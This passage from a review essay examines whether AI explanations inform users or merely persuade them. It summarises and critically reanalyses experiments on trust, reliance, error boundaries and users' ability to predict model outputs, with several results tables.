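That result concerned systems built for one narrow task. Palod and colleagues argue that language models change the problem, because researchers developed methods for studying reliance around structured explanations such as heatmaps and lists of feature scores. A language model writes fluent prose about almost any question. They cite work by Sharma and colleagues in which people who saw one explanation at a time rated unfaithful explanations as no less trustworthy than genuine ones.

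### Length, tone and wording

If people respond to fluency, then features of a text that have nothing to do with its accuracy, such as its length, should change how they respond. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2025) compared people's confidence in a model's answers with the model's internal confidence. People who read the model's ordinary explanations overestimated how often it was right. Longer explanations made them more confident, although the answers were no more accurate. But when the researchers reworded the explanations to reflect the model's internal confidence, people estimated its accuracy more closely and got better at telling right answers from wrong ones. So wording can evidently inform people too, if it reflects how likely the answer is to be right.

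Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, varied the tone of an explanation and the errors in it. They gave each of 800 online workers a picture and a short description of a moral situation, a model's verdict that the behaviour was acceptable or unacceptable, and the reasoning behind the verdict. In some versions, the researchers removed a necessary step, inserted a contradiction or added an invented detail. They also wrote the reasoning in a hedged tone ("might", "perhaps"), a neutral one or a confident one ("clearly", "without doubt"). Participants said whether the reasoning contained an error, then rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed with the verdict and how much they would trust the system to make similar judgements.

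| Reasoning shown | Reported an error | Agreement (1–7) | Trust (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No error | 15.5% | 4.21 | 3.23 |
| Missing step | 39.4% | 4.00 | 2.86 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 3.52 | 2.33 |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 3.38 | 2.22 |

About two-thirds of readers noticed when the reasoning contradicted itself or included something made up, and trust was about a point lower in those cases than for sound reasoning. Readers who spotted an error rated their trust at 1.99 on average, while those who missed one rated it at 3.12, almost as high as people who had read sound reasoning. Missing steps were the hardest fault to notice, and also the most common one when Park and colleagues examined unaltered reasoning from six models. Some participants may have thought a missing step was too obvious to need stating, as people usually do with gaps in each other's arguments.

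Confident wording reduced reports of errors from 47% with a neutral tone to 40.5%, while trust stayed at 2.70. Tone therefore seems to affect how closely people check an argument without making them feel more trusting, and a survey about trust would have missed this effect. Whether confident wording made people worse at finding errors is less certain, because the averages for tone appear to include reasoning without errors, so part of the drop may come from fewer false alarms. Participants also probably read more critically than people who aren't asked to look for errors, since they had to say whether there was an error before doing anything else.

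In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026), openly persuasive explanations did no more damage than neutral ones. The 320 participants read descriptions of real people and predicted whether a student would pass a course, or whether an adult earned more than a certain income. All of them saw a prediction by GPT-4o, an OpenAI model. A quarter saw nothing else, and the others also read an explanation that was neutral, somewhat persuasive or extremely persuasive. Each person made 20 decisions and learned after each one whether they had been right.

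The researchers preregistered the prediction that more persuasive explanations would make people follow the AI more often and decide less accurately. Accuracy didn't differ detectably between the four groups. People did follow the AI more when they had an explanation, but the increase was clearest with the neutral version. The increase with the somewhat persuasive version fell short of significance, and the extreme version seemed to work less well than either, perhaps because readers recognised the exaggeration and discounted it. Even the neutral explanation made people follow the AI more often, which is what the persuasion view predicts if people respond to the presence of a sensible-sounding argument rather than to salesmanship.

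Marusich and colleagues then looked separately at right and wrong predictions. People in every group followed right predictions more often than wrong ones, so they could partly tell them apart. But much of the increase with explanations came from cases where the AI was wrong. The researchers had not planned this analysis in advance, so it carries less weight than the main results. The result still agrees with Bansal and colleagues' finding, with a different kind of explanation and a much more fluent system.

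### Explanations of exam answers

Palod and colleagues make the strongest claim for the persuasion view. They conclude that reasoning traces and post-hoc explanations are "persuasive but not informative", and that only arguments for and against an answer help people tell whether it is correct. Their experiment with exam problems tests this well, and the published figures are detailed enough to check the claim.

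Each of the five conditions had 25 people. One group saw only the problem and the AI's answer. The other four groups also saw either the full reasoning trace, a summary of the trace, a justification of the answer, or arguments for and against it. Everyone judged eight answers, half of them wrong, and earned 25 cents for each correct judgement. Four of the problems were the same for everyone, and the other four were drawn at random from a larger set.

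The first four columns below come from the paper. The last two show d′ and the criterion calculated from the pooled percentages, which Palod and colleagues did not do. A more negative criterion means people accepted answers more readily.

| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | False trust | Judgements correct | d′ | Criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 47.3% | 53.8% | 0.16 | −0.18 |
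| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 41.9% | 60.4% | 0.57 | −0.39 |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 43.6% | 56.2% | 0.39 | −0.22 |
| Justification | 74.0% | 58.0% | 43.9% | 58.3% | 0.44 | −0.42 |
| For and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 40.9% | 60.4% | 0.54 | −0.19 |

False trust, the share of accepted answers that were wrong, was highest with no explanation. This contradicts the paper's introduction, where the researchers write that traces and post-hoc explanations significantly increased false trust compared with the baseline. They acknowledge the high baseline figure in a footnote and attribute it to participants' limited knowledge, which left them unable to judge an answer on its own. That is probably true, but it implies that the explanations gave people something to judge by.

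The results for reasoning traces are especially hard to reconcile with the claim. Compared with the baseline, people who saw a trace accepted many more of the right answers and almost exactly the same share of the wrong ones. Their d′ was slightly higher than that of people who saw arguments for and against. They also accepted answers more readily overall, so the traces appear to have both persuaded and informed them. Summaries and justifications were also associated with a higher d′ than the baseline. Only justifications raised acceptance of wrong answers, by about four percentage points.

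Arguments for and against an answer have an advantage, though a narrower one than the paper claims. They were the only addition clearly associated with people accepting fewer wrong answers and more right ones, and they hardly changed how willing people were to accept answers overall. If the arguments had simply made people doubtful, they should have accepted fewer right answers too.

The one published example, an integral that the AI had solved correctly, suggests how arguments for and against an answer might help readers. The arguments in favour go through the calculation, while the arguments against list mistakes that someone could make, such as misapplying a symmetry rule, without showing that the AI made any of them. A reader who notices how weak the objections are has a reason to accept the answer. If the answer were wrong, the objections might point to a real mistake. The model's trace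 for the same integral can also help a careful reader, because it shows the model checking whether the symmetry rule always holds and deriving it again.

These results are tentative because each condition had only 25 people, and each percentage in the first two columns rests on about 100 answers. The drop in wrong answers accepted, from 54% to 47%, is about one standard error and could easily be chance. The rise in right answers accepted with a trace is about two standard errors. Both comparisons treat each person's eight answers as independent, which makes the estimates look more precise than they are. The table therefore doesn't prove that traces help people, or show that they fail to inform them.

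Palod and colleagues also split the judgements by how well people thought they knew the problem. On problems they said they could not solve at all, where they had little to go on except the explanation, people were right 47% of the time with the answer alone, 51% with a justification, 57% with arguments for and against, and 59% with a trace. False trust was also lowest with a trace. On problems people said they already knew, accuracy was highest with the answer alone (80%) and lowest with arguments for and against (62%). Some of these groups are very small, but it seems reasonable that a person who knows the answer gains little from reading a case against it.

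A different part of the experiment supports the persuasion view better. After each judgement, participants who had seen an explanation said whether it had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. They said yes for 83% of the justifications but only 56.5% of the reasoning traces. Yet the justifications had no connection to the AI's reasoning, because they came from a different model that the researchers had told to explain why the answer was correct.

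Participants accepted 87% of answers when they rated the trace helpful and 36% when they didn't. For wrong answers alone, the published percentages imply acceptance rates of about 84% and 22%. We would expect this pattern if participants relied on a feeling of understanding instead of checking the answer. But they rated the trace after judging the answer, and having just decided that an answer was right may have inclined them to call its trace helpful. The experiment can't separate these two effects.

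### Trust and performance across many studies

Individual experiments disagree partly because they are small and use different tasks. Two recent meta-analyses combine the results of many studies on the two halves of the persuasion view, one on trust and the other on how well people perform.

Atf and Lewis (2025), in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, combined 90 studies, mostly of systems other than generative AI, and found an average correlation of about 0.2 between explainability and trust. They call this correlation moderate in the abstract and weak in the results. It is weak by the usual conventions, with explainability accounting for about 4% of the variation in trust. The studies' results also varied much more than chance would produce.

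Who built a system can matter more to users' trust than an explanation of how it works. Atf and Lewis describe a project in Vienna in which residents used a tool that estimated their carbon footprint. The residents appreciated the detailed account of the calculation, but they trusted the tool mostly because university researchers had built it rather than a company. In Lee and See's terms, they trusted the tool because of its purpose, and information about its process made little difference.

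*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) combined 33 studies in which people chose between options and their choices could be scored as right or wrong. People who saw an AI's answer and an explanation did better than people with no help, by about half a standard deviation. Most of that gain came from the answer, because people who saw both did only 0.09 standard deviations better than people who saw the answer alone, an estimate based on 7,706 participants.

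Even that may be too high. Haag rated each study for risk of bias, meaning weaknesses such as unclear random assignment or selective reporting. The added benefit of explanations was 0.28 standard deviations in high-risk studies, 0.11 in those with some concerns and 0.05 in low-risk studies, where it was not significantly different from zero. The type of explanation made no detectable difference, whether it scored the inputs, gave similar examples or described what would have changed the answer.

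The two meta-analyses can be compared on one scale with a rough conversion. If the correlation of 0.2 came from comparing equal groups with and without explanations, it would equal a difference of about 0.4 standard deviations. About 66 in 100 people with explanations would then trust the system more than the average person without them, but only about 54 in 100 would perform better than the average person without them. Explanations therefore appear to raise trust roughly four times as much as they raise performance.

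That comparison favours the persuasion view, but the two meta-analyses cover different studies, and Atf and Lewis don't say how many of their correlations come from experiments that gave explanations to some people and withheld them from others. People who already trust a system may also rate it as easier to understand, which would produce a correlation even if no explanation had persuaded anybody. Haag's result also doesn't show that people learned nothing about the systems, because the analysis left out studies that asked participants to predict what a model would do.

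### When the system is usually right

Defenders of explanations can fairly reply to much of this evidence that a rise in acceptance may be helpful, because people who accept more answers from a system that is usually right will make better decisions. Patients are likewise worse off when they ignore sound medical advice because nobody explained it.

How far this goes depends on how often the system is right. Take a choice between two options, where anyone who rejects a wrong answer automatically picks the right one. If the system is right with probability p, and explanations raise acceptance of right answers by R percentage points and of wrong answers by W, then the share of correct decisions changes by

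p × R − (1 − p) × W.

If explanations raise acceptance of right and wrong answers equally, say by 10 percentage points, the share of correct decisions doesn't change when the system is right half the time. It rises by 4 points when the system is right 70% of the time, and by 9 points when it is right 95% of the time. Whether the extra acceptance is worthwhile also depends on how harmful each kind of mistake is. With the 70% system, it is worthwhile as long as wrongly accepting an answer is less than 2.3 times as harmful as wrongly rejecting one. With the 95% system, the limit is 19 times.

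Palod and colleagues made half of their answers wrong because people who trust everything a nearly perfect system says are right most of the time, so every kind of explanation looks good and an experiment can't show which ones help people judge. This makes their experiment a stress test rather than a picture of ordinary use. If participants had accepted right and wrong answers at the same rates as in the experiment, but the AI had been right 90% of the time, traces would have improved their judgements by about 13 points, justifications by 12, and arguments for and against by only 7. If the AI had been right 20% of the time, arguments for and against would still have improved judgements by 7 points and traces by 3, while justifications would have made them very slightly worse. The best kind of explanation therefore depends on how accurate the system is, which users often don't know.

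Marusich and colleagues come closer to the case the reply describes, since their AI was right between about two-thirds and three-quarters of the time. Extra acceptance spread evenly over its predictions should have made people slightly more accurate. Their accuracy did not measurably improve, but this is weak evidence against the reply, because an even rise of 5 points would have added only about 2 points of accuracy, which an experiment of this size could easily miss. The uneven rise is more worrying, because with an AI that is right 70% of the time, explanations stop improving accuracy if they raise acceptance of wrong answers 2.3 times as much as acceptance of right ones.

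The reply also has a limit, however accurate the system is. If people accept an answer because its explanation reads well, they will also accept answers from a worse system that writes equally well, and from the same system when it starts to fail. People whose job is to catch errors, such as an engineer who overrides false alarms, contribute less the more uniformly they agree with the system. And if the aim is only to get people to rely on a system that is right 95% of the time, it is more direct to show them evidence of that accuracy.

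## The view that users learn a model from its record of right and wrong answers

A third view also starts from evidence of how often a system is right. It holds that users learn what a system can do by watching where it succeeds and fails. Most people get to know their colleagues this way. After a few months in an office, they know whose figures need checking, though nobody has told them how anyone else thinks. An overall accuracy figure doesn't show which answers to doubt, so users need to know where the system tends to fail, and on this view they learn that from its results rather than its explanations.

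In *Beyond Accuracy*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) distinguish how a system works from when it errs, and point out that an explanation can tell users the first without telling them the second. The doctor who had learned when to trust a readmission system, without knowing why, knew something about when it errs.

### The error boundary

Bansal and colleagues define a system's error boundary as a function, f: (x, h(x)) → {T, F}, that marks whether the system's output h(x) is correct for each input x. A user's mental model of the system's reliability is a guess at this function. Where the guess is wrong, the user will either accept a wrong answer or override a right one.

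Some boundaries should be easier to learn than others. A boundary is parsimonious if it has a short description, such as "wrong about old patients with high blood pressure". It is less parsimonious if the system is also wrong about young patients with low blood pressure. A boundary is stochastic if the system is sometimes right about cases that fit the pattern, or sometimes wrong about cases that don't. Errors can also seem random to a user who can't see their cause. Boundaries should also be harder to learn when more features describe each case, because there are more possible patterns.

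To test these ideas, the researchers had people play a game on a simulated assembly line. An AI system called Marvin labelled each object as defective or not. Accepting the label earned the player 4 cents if it was right and lost 16 cents if it was wrong. The player could instead press a button that gave the correct label but earned nothing. With these payoffs, accepting a label is worthwhile only if it is more than 80% likely to be right. The game assigned defects at random, so nobody could learn to spot them. Players could make money only by working out when Marvin failed, and they were given no explanations.

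On average, players came closer to the best possible score as the rounds went on. In one player's log, for example, Marvin was wrong about small circles. The player first learned to override Marvin on small red circles, but then accepted its wrong answers on small blue ones several times. After learning to override those, the player again accepted a wrong answer on a small red circle, and began to treat all small circles alike only after that loss.

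Players scored less when Marvin's errors followed two separate patterns instead of one, and when the objects had more visible features. They still improved when Marvin failed on only 85% or 70% of the objects that fit the pattern. But when it also failed on 15% of the objects outside the pattern, the share of players choosing correctly stayed near half. The payoffs may have contributed, because accepting Marvin's label outside the pattern then earned an average of one cent instead of four, and a cautious player might reasonably have stopped accepting those labels.

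Each version of the game had 25 players, and the researchers discarded the lowest-scoring quarter to remove people who weren't trying. That may also have removed people who tried and never learned, which would make learning look easier than it was. The experiment dates from a time when most AI advice came from systems that did one narrow task. It still shows that people can learn a simple boundary from outcomes alone if they see the outcome every time, but a language model's failures can seldom be described as briefly as "small circles".

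### Guessing from one answer to the next

People use language models for too many tasks to test a model on each one first, so they see how it handles one question and infer how it would handle others. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, call this inference the human generalisation function. They write it as b(x | x′, f), a person's belief that model f will answer question x correctly after seeing its answer to a different question x′.

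In their survey, participants rated how likely an unnamed language model was to get a question right. They then saw how a model had answered another question, and could revise their rating. The researchers collected 18,972 of these judgements on questions from 79 test tasks, including law, mathematics and reasoning puzzles. For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, nobody revised their rating. The researchers therefore trained BERT, a small and fairly old language model, to predict which pairs would lead to revisions, and used more of those.

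Wrong answers changed beliefs more often than right ones. In BERT's predictions, which follow the pattern in the survey, the average chance of a change was 46% after a wrong answer and 32% after a right one. The difficulty of the question also seems to matter. If a model gets a basic question about colours right, people don't expect it to do better in chemistry, but if it gets the question wrong, they expect it to do worse.

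This way of generalising can make a stronger model worse in use. Vafa and colleagues imagine one model that can do only arithmetic, and another that can also do multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus. A user soon learns the first model's limits and gives it only arithmetic, so every answer is right. A user who sees the second model do arithmetic and multivariable calculus will probably trust it with all mathematics. If that user asks equal numbers of arithmetic, single-variable and multivariable calculus questions, a third of the answers will be wrong.

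The researchers looked for this effect in eight real models by comparing people's predicted beliefs about each model with what it got right. They varied how sure a user would have to be before using the model. At a threshold of 50%, which suits mistakes that do little harm, GPT-4 matched best, scoring 0.57 while the others scored between 0.47 and 0.53. At 99%, which suits a mistake 99 times as harmful as a missed opportunity, GPT-4 came last because its good answers had led people to expect success on questions it failed.

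The ranking at 99% is fragile because GPT-4 scored 0.379 and the best model 0.392, the scores are based on 500 sampled pairs of questions, and the beliefs came from BERT rather than directly from people. The argument is more convincing than the measurement. It still applies to the much better models that have since replaced GPT-4, because a model of any strength can mislead users if its successes suggest abilities it lacks.

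### What people do once they know the answer

If users judge a model mainly by whether its answers are right, correctness should affect their ratings more than other information on the screen. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When Should I Trust This?* with 5,151 American adults who used AI at least monthly. Each participant saw a screenshot of a chatbot answering one question, about a house plant, a physics problem or the dose of a blood-pressure drug. The answer was right for some participants and wrong for others. Most screenshots also included a cue about reliability, such as a "high confidence" label, a confidence figure of 85% or 30%, or source icons. Participants rated the chatbot, learned whether its answer was right, and rated it again.

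The signs had small effects on the first ratings. Trust was highest with confidence labels and lowest with percentages, but the difference was only about an eighth of a standard deviation. People also had trouble telling right answers from wrong ones, rating their accuracy at 3.78 and 3.63 out of 5, although one of the wrong answers advised watering a snake plant every day. Once participants knew the outcome, the type of sign had no detectable effect on trust, but whether the answer was right changed it by 1.9 standard deviations.

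Wrong answers again changed trust more than right ones did. Among people who had seen some sign of confidence, trust rose by 0.45 points on the five-point scale after a right answer and fell by 1.42 after a wrong one. Warren and colleagues also found that trust fell further when the wrong answer had come with a sign of high confidence.

The result is good evidence that people care about outcomes when they know them, but weaker evidence that they build a mental model of the system from them. Each person saw a single answer, and the second set of questions reminded them whether it had been right. Trust that falls so far after one mistake is based on the latest answer rather than a record of answers. Even a chatbot that is right 95% of the time will get the first question wrong for about one new user in twenty.

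The signs may also have had little effect because people disagree about what they mean. In interviews with eight chatbot users, some thought a confidence percentage was the chance that the answer was right, and others thought it was the share of the answer that was accurate or came from the source. One took high confidence to mean that the system had already double-checked.

### Learning over many answers

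Han, Balepur and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Users' Mental Models of Speech Translation in Human-AI Collaboration*, gave people more of a record to learn from. Their 45 participants were given 16 passages of spoken French with machine translations into English. For each sentence, they could keep the machine's translation or replace it with a professional one. A separate program then used the finished passage to answer a multiple-choice question. If it answered correctly, the participant earned up to 12 points, minus a deduction for each sentence replaced. If a mistranslation they had missed led to a wrong answer, they lost six points.

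Participants with good or moderate French made better choices as they went along. Those with only basic French did not, and tended to replace more sentences to be safe. Participants improved most at catching incomplete or unnatural English and errors caused by unclear audio. They had the most trouble with errors linked to the topic. The researchers had chosen passages so that most of the bad translations were about sport and most of the good ones about science, and participants knew that every passage would be about one or the other. "Distrust translations about sport" is about as simple as a pattern of errors can be, yet participants made little progress with it, so evidently a pattern has to be noticeable as well as simple for users to learn it.

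Some participants also had help. One group saw a transcript of what the system had heard, and another saw highlights on likely errors.

| | Average final score | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 46.9 | 64.6% |
| Transcript | 49.8 | 68.0% |
| Highlighted errors | 38.5 | 70.0% |

People with highlights used up their points replacing almost anything highlighted, though this made more answers correct. Han and colleagues conclude that highlights encouraged overreliance, whereas transcripts gave people clues about why translations went wrong. If so, an explanation can help people learn from a record, and the first and third views are less opposed than they seem. But the benefit of transcripts came from people with moderate French, while fluent speakers scored lower with transcripts than without them. Each of these subgroups had only five or six members.

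Another approach is to tell users directly where a system is weak. In *Beyond Predictions*, Behzad, Gurney and colleagues (2025) asked 272 people to judge whether individual Californians earned more than $80,000 a year. All but a control group received advice from a model that was right 80% of the time. The researchers trained a second model on the first one's mistakes, in effect estimating its error boundary. They used this second model to show one group how accurate the first was for people similar to the person they were judging.

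Participants made 10 practice decisions and 40 that counted, and learned after each one whether they had been right. People with no AI scored 78.0% on average, people who saw only the model's predictions scored 79.0%, and people who were also told that the model was 80% accurate scored 79.6%. People who saw its accuracy on similar cases scored 81.5%, and people who saw its confidence in each prediction scored 82.5%. Only the last two groups did significantly better than people with no AI.

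The simplest version of the third view has difficulty explaining the results of the group that saw only predictions. Its members had 50 rounds to learn the model's record, but still scored slightly less than the 80% they would have got by copying the model's predictions. The boundary between the model's right and wrong predictions may have been too complicated to learn. The second model needed a decision tree with 517 nodes to describe that boundary, and even then classified the predictions correctly only 66% of the time.

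Being told about weaknesses also misled people in some cases. The researchers had arranged for the figure on the screen to be misleadingly high for half of the model's wrong predictions. People who saw either kind of figure were less likely than others to follow a wrong prediction when the figure was low, but more likely to follow one when it was high. The groups who saw the model's advice didn't differ in how well they said they understood it. People decided better without feeling that they understood more, which is roughly the opposite of the pattern that the persuasion view describes.

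### Lessons before use

Onboarding is a short course that people take before they work with a system. In *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*, Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023) built one around cases in which people relied on an AI system too much or too little. Their software searched for groups of such cases, and a language model described each group, for example as uncongested roads at night.

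In each lesson, the user saw the AI's answer to one example from a group, judged the example themselves, and then learned whether they and the AI had been right. Next they read a description of the whole group and were told how accurate people and the AI were on it and whether to use or ignore the AI there. They could also browse more examples. At the end, they repeated the lessons they had got wrong.

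The researchers tried this on two tasks. In one, people looked for traffic lights in blurred photographs of roads. In the other, they answered exam questions with help from GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI chatbot model.

| Correct answers | Traffic lights | Exam questions |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 79.0% | 72.9% |
| Person alone | 78.5% | 52.8% |
| Person with AI | 77.2% | 75.0% |
| Person with AI, after onboarding | 82.6% | 74.4% |

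In the traffic-light task, people working with the AI did no better than the person or the AI alone without onboarding, but better than both with it. The gain of 5.4 points over people without onboarding was statistically significant, with 50 people in each condition. People who saw only examples and outcomes, with no descriptions, reached 80.4%, which was not significantly better than no onboarding. Their examples also came from a different search method, so the lack of descriptions may not fully explain the weaker result. In an earlier experiment by the same researchers, people had to describe the groups of examples themselves. Only half did so accurately, and they made better decisions than the rest. People seem to benefit when someone else works out from the record where the model tends to be right or wrong.

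Onboarding made no difference on the exam questions. Mozannar and colleagues suggest that the AI outperformed the participants by too wide a margin, and that GPT-3.5's explanations already often expressed uncertainty. In *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025) suspected that the problem was how the experiment measured success. A person may realise that the AI will probably get a question wrong and still have no better answer, so they asked 20 people only whether they would use the AI on each of 20 questions, before and after lessons on its strengths and weaknesses.

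Eighteen of the 20 participants predicted the AI's failures better after the lessons, and the average gain was large (0.88 standard deviations). But the study had no comparison group, used the same questions before and after the lessons, and recruited only doctoral students in language technology and their friends. The lessons also made predictions worse on some subjects. On questions about moral scenarios, accuracy fell from 64% to 12%, apparently because participants applied warnings and assurances that didn't fit.

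Stringham and colleagues also asked which failures are worth teaching. They measure a group of similar cases by its coverage, which is its share of all the model's errors, and its error ratio, which is its number of wrong answers per right answer. Teaching users about a group is most useful when both are high. On school mathematics problems sorted by the skill they required, GPT-3.5 had five groups with an error ratio of at least 0.5, which together covered 37.6% of its errors. The stronger GPT-4o had only one, which covered 11.2%. Sorting the problems differently might reveal other patterns. But if improving a model generally removes the large groups first, the remaining errors will be more like the scattered ones that Marvin's players couldn't learn to predict.

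### Missing feedback, rare failures and new conditions

Nearly all of these experiments told people promptly whether an answer was right. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports that people given such feedback adjusted their reliance to a model's accuracy within a few rounds, but warns that such feedback may be the exception. People mostly ask language models about things they don't know, and someone who takes dietary or career advice may wait years to find out whether it was good. In a survey of 1,000 American chatbot users by Warren and colleagues, only 14 said they always verified answers. Most people therefore know only about the errors they happened to notice, so a system with plausible errors looks better to them than one with absurd errors.

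Users can test a system on questions they can already answer, but they must then generalise to questions they can't, with the risks that Vafa and colleagues describe. Feedback also doesn't always change users' beliefs. *The Belief Update Gate* (2026) describes corrective feedback that repeatedly failed to change what people reported believing about an AI system, perhaps partly because early results influenced how they interpreted later ones. It proposes testing prompts to reflect and running summaries of performance. A summary would at least save users from having to keep count in their heads.

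Rare failures are a problem even for a user with perfect feedback and a perfect memory. Suppose a system always fails on a kind of case that makes up one in 200. After 100 cases, about 61% of users will never have seen one, and most of the others will have seen only one, which is too little to reveal a pattern. A developer can test the system on thousands of cases and give users what *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (Cabrera, Perer and Hong, 2023) calls behaviour descriptions, which are details of how the system performs on particular kinds of case. These descriptions will still miss any failure that doesn't appear in the test cases.

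The most serious objection is that a record covers only the conditions that produced it. What users learn from it may not apply to new kinds of cases, and a developer can make it inaccurate by updating the model. Knowing something about how the system came to work as it does may help in these situations. *Mental Models of AI Agents in a Cooperative Game Setting* found that players who won more often had better estimates of their AI partner's abilities, but it treats analysis of behaviour as an addition to understanding the technology, not a replacement. Mozannar and colleagues' participants had both kinds of information. Before they started, they read that the traffic-light system was 86% accurate on images without traffic lights and that its training images came from New York and the San Francisco Bay Area. A driver in Tokyo could make little use of the accuracy figure, but the source of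 the training images would be a good reason to be careful.

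## Whether explanations help people predict what a model will do

If explanations teach people how a model works, reading them should help people predict its next answer. Researchers have been testing this since about 2018, and the gains have mostly been small, uneven or limited to some participants.

### Two early experiments

Hase and Bansal gave their simulation tests to 32 undergraduates who had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics. The students predicted whether one model would classify a sentence from a film review as positive or negative, and whether another would predict that a person earned more than $50,000. Without explanations, they correctly predicted the model's output about 63% of the time for reviews and 71% for incomes.

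Hase and Bansal found that only two of the five kinds of explanation clearly helped people predict a model's outputs. LIME's feature scores raised people's accuracy on income data by 11 percentage points. Prototypes, which compare the input with a similar known case, raised accuracy in the counterfactual test by 9.5 points. Hase and Bansal made 20 such comparisons, so one could easily have looked significant by chance. The margins of error were around 10 points either way, so the other explanations may have helped by amounts the experiment couldn't detect.

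One of their examples shows how a true explanation can fail to help. The model gave a positive rating to "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events." According to one explanation, the word "bittersweet" was enough for that rating. The students then had to predict the rating of a version that began "A teary film", but the explanation only applied to sentences containing "bittersweet". After seeing explanations of various kinds, students got only 7 of 13 predictions about this sentence right, no better than before.

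The students also rated how well each explanation showed why the system produced its output. Their ratings did not predict whether they got the next question right.

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) ran four experiments in which a total of 3,800 people estimated apartment prices with the help of a simple formula that added up an amount for each feature. Some people saw the formula itself, which used either two features or eight, and others saw only the price it gave. Every version gave the same prices.

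People who saw the two-feature formula were best at predicting the model's price, and people who saw the eight-feature formula were worst. But the best predictors followed the model no more closely than others did, even though copying it would have improved their estimates. Being able to predict a model therefore doesn't necessarily help people make decisions with it. When the model priced an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms far too high, people who could see a formula corrected the mistake less than people who couldn't. A note pointing out the odd layout almost removed this difference, so Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that the extra detail had distracted people.

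### How accurate a highlight has to be

Developers often use automated tests to score how correct explanations are, assuming that a more correct explanation gives people a better understanding. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this assumption using explanations whose correctness the researchers could set exactly.

In one study, 200 participants saw jagged lines on a chart and predicted whether an AI system would label each one A or B. Each line was a random series of 200 points with an extra peak or valley, 30 points wide, added somewhere along it. An added peak made the line an A, and an added valley made it a B. The random part had peaks and valleys of about the same size, so the added one was hard to pick out. A heatmap highlighted where to look. For one group, it was centred on the added feature. For the other three groups, the researchers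 shifted it sideways so that only 85%, 70% or 55% of the highlighted area covered the feature.

Even a perfect highlight showed people only where to look, not that peaks meant A. They had to work that out from 20 practice lines, seeing the label after each one. They then predicted the labels of 20 new lines with highlights but no feedback. Participants could therefore learn from both the highlights and the past labels, and knowledge of the subject could not help them.

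| Highlight on the feature | Average accuracy | Standard deviation | Named the right pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | .690 | .237 | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | .625 | .179 | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | .544 | .131 | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | .525 | .125 | 2 of 48 |

Guessing would give an accuracy of .50. For each drop in correctness, Baer and colleagues tested whether accuracy fell at all and whether they could rule out a fall of 10 points or more, which is two extra mistakes in 20. Accuracy was clearly lower at 70% and 55% correctness than at 100%, and lower at 70% than at 85%. Between 70% and 55%, they detected no fall and could rule out one of 10 points or more. The comparison between 100% and 85% was inconclusive because the data fit both no fall and a fall of more than 10 points.

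Baer and colleagues interpret this as a threshold somewhere between 100% and 70%, below which highlights stop being useful and making them worse does little further harm. But a steady decline that stops near chance would produce the same figures. The first two steps lowered accuracy by similar amounts, 6.6 and 8.1 points, and accuracy levelled off when it was already close to .50, where people are nearly guessing and can't get much worse. Under either interpretation, a highlight that was mostly in the right place left people little better than guessing.

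The averages also don't show that some people learned the task and others didn't. With fully correct highlights, 23 of the 51 participants got at least 16 of the 20 lines right, which someone guessing would do about once in 170 attempts. Many of the others stayed near .50. With highlights that were 70% or 55% correct, nobody scored above .75, and the scores varied only slightly more than guesses would. Less correct highlights mainly reduced the number of people who learned the task, rather than lowering everyone's score a little.

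Only 14 of the 51 people with fully correct highlights mentioned the peaks and valleys when asked what pattern the AI system used. Twelve of those 14 were among the 23 best predictors. Of the other 11 in that group, nine described a different pattern and two said they had found none. These 11 may have known the rule without being able to put it into words, or they may have relied on another cue that usually worked. They had a functional mental model, good enough for prediction, but there is no sign that they had a structural one.

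Participants could not easily tell when they had failed to learn. When the highlights were fully correct, 59% agreed that they understood how the AI system worked. When the highlights were 70% and 55% correct, hardly anyone could predict the system, yet 40% and 37% respectively still agreed. People's ratings of the explanations correlated with their accuracy in predicting the system only when the highlights were fully correct, and even then only modestly (0.28 to 0.43).

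The experiment had no group without highlights, so it can't show whether a misplaced highlight is worse than none. It also didn't use a real AI system. The researchers assigned the labels by a single rule that always held, whereas real models use many rules, most of which have exceptions. A task this simple should have favoured explanations, but more than half of the people with perfect highlights still scored below 16 out of 20.

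### Predicting a language model's next answer

Hong and Roth tested written explanations, which are much closer to what chatbot users see. Their 28 volunteers were students, from undergraduates to doctoral candidates, and most used language models often. The volunteers predicted GPT-4's answers to follow-up questions, first without its explanation of its original answer and then with it. The study used 50 original questions, each with seven kinds of follow-up.

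| Follow-up question | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Adds relevant facts | .76 | .82 |
| Replaces a key term | .76 | .80 |
| Changes a word such as "all" to "some" | .82 | .84 |
| Changes an assumption ("If…") | .36 | .40 |
| Written by GPT-3.5 | .56 | .54 |
| Written by GPT-4 | .46 | .47 |
| Written by Llama 3.3 | .58 | .58 |
| All | .614 | .634 |

Average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5, while accuracy rose by two percentage points, or about 15 more correct predictions out of 700 (100 of each kind).

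A gain of this size may well be noise. Because the questions had yes/no answers, every changed prediction either corrected a mistake or created one. If participants changed 100 of their 700 predictions on the second round, and each change was as likely to hurt as to help, the number of corrections and the number of new mistakes would differ by about 15 or more roughly one time in seven. Chance would produce such a difference more often if participants changed more predictions. Each volunteer also made many of the predictions, which adds uncertainty.

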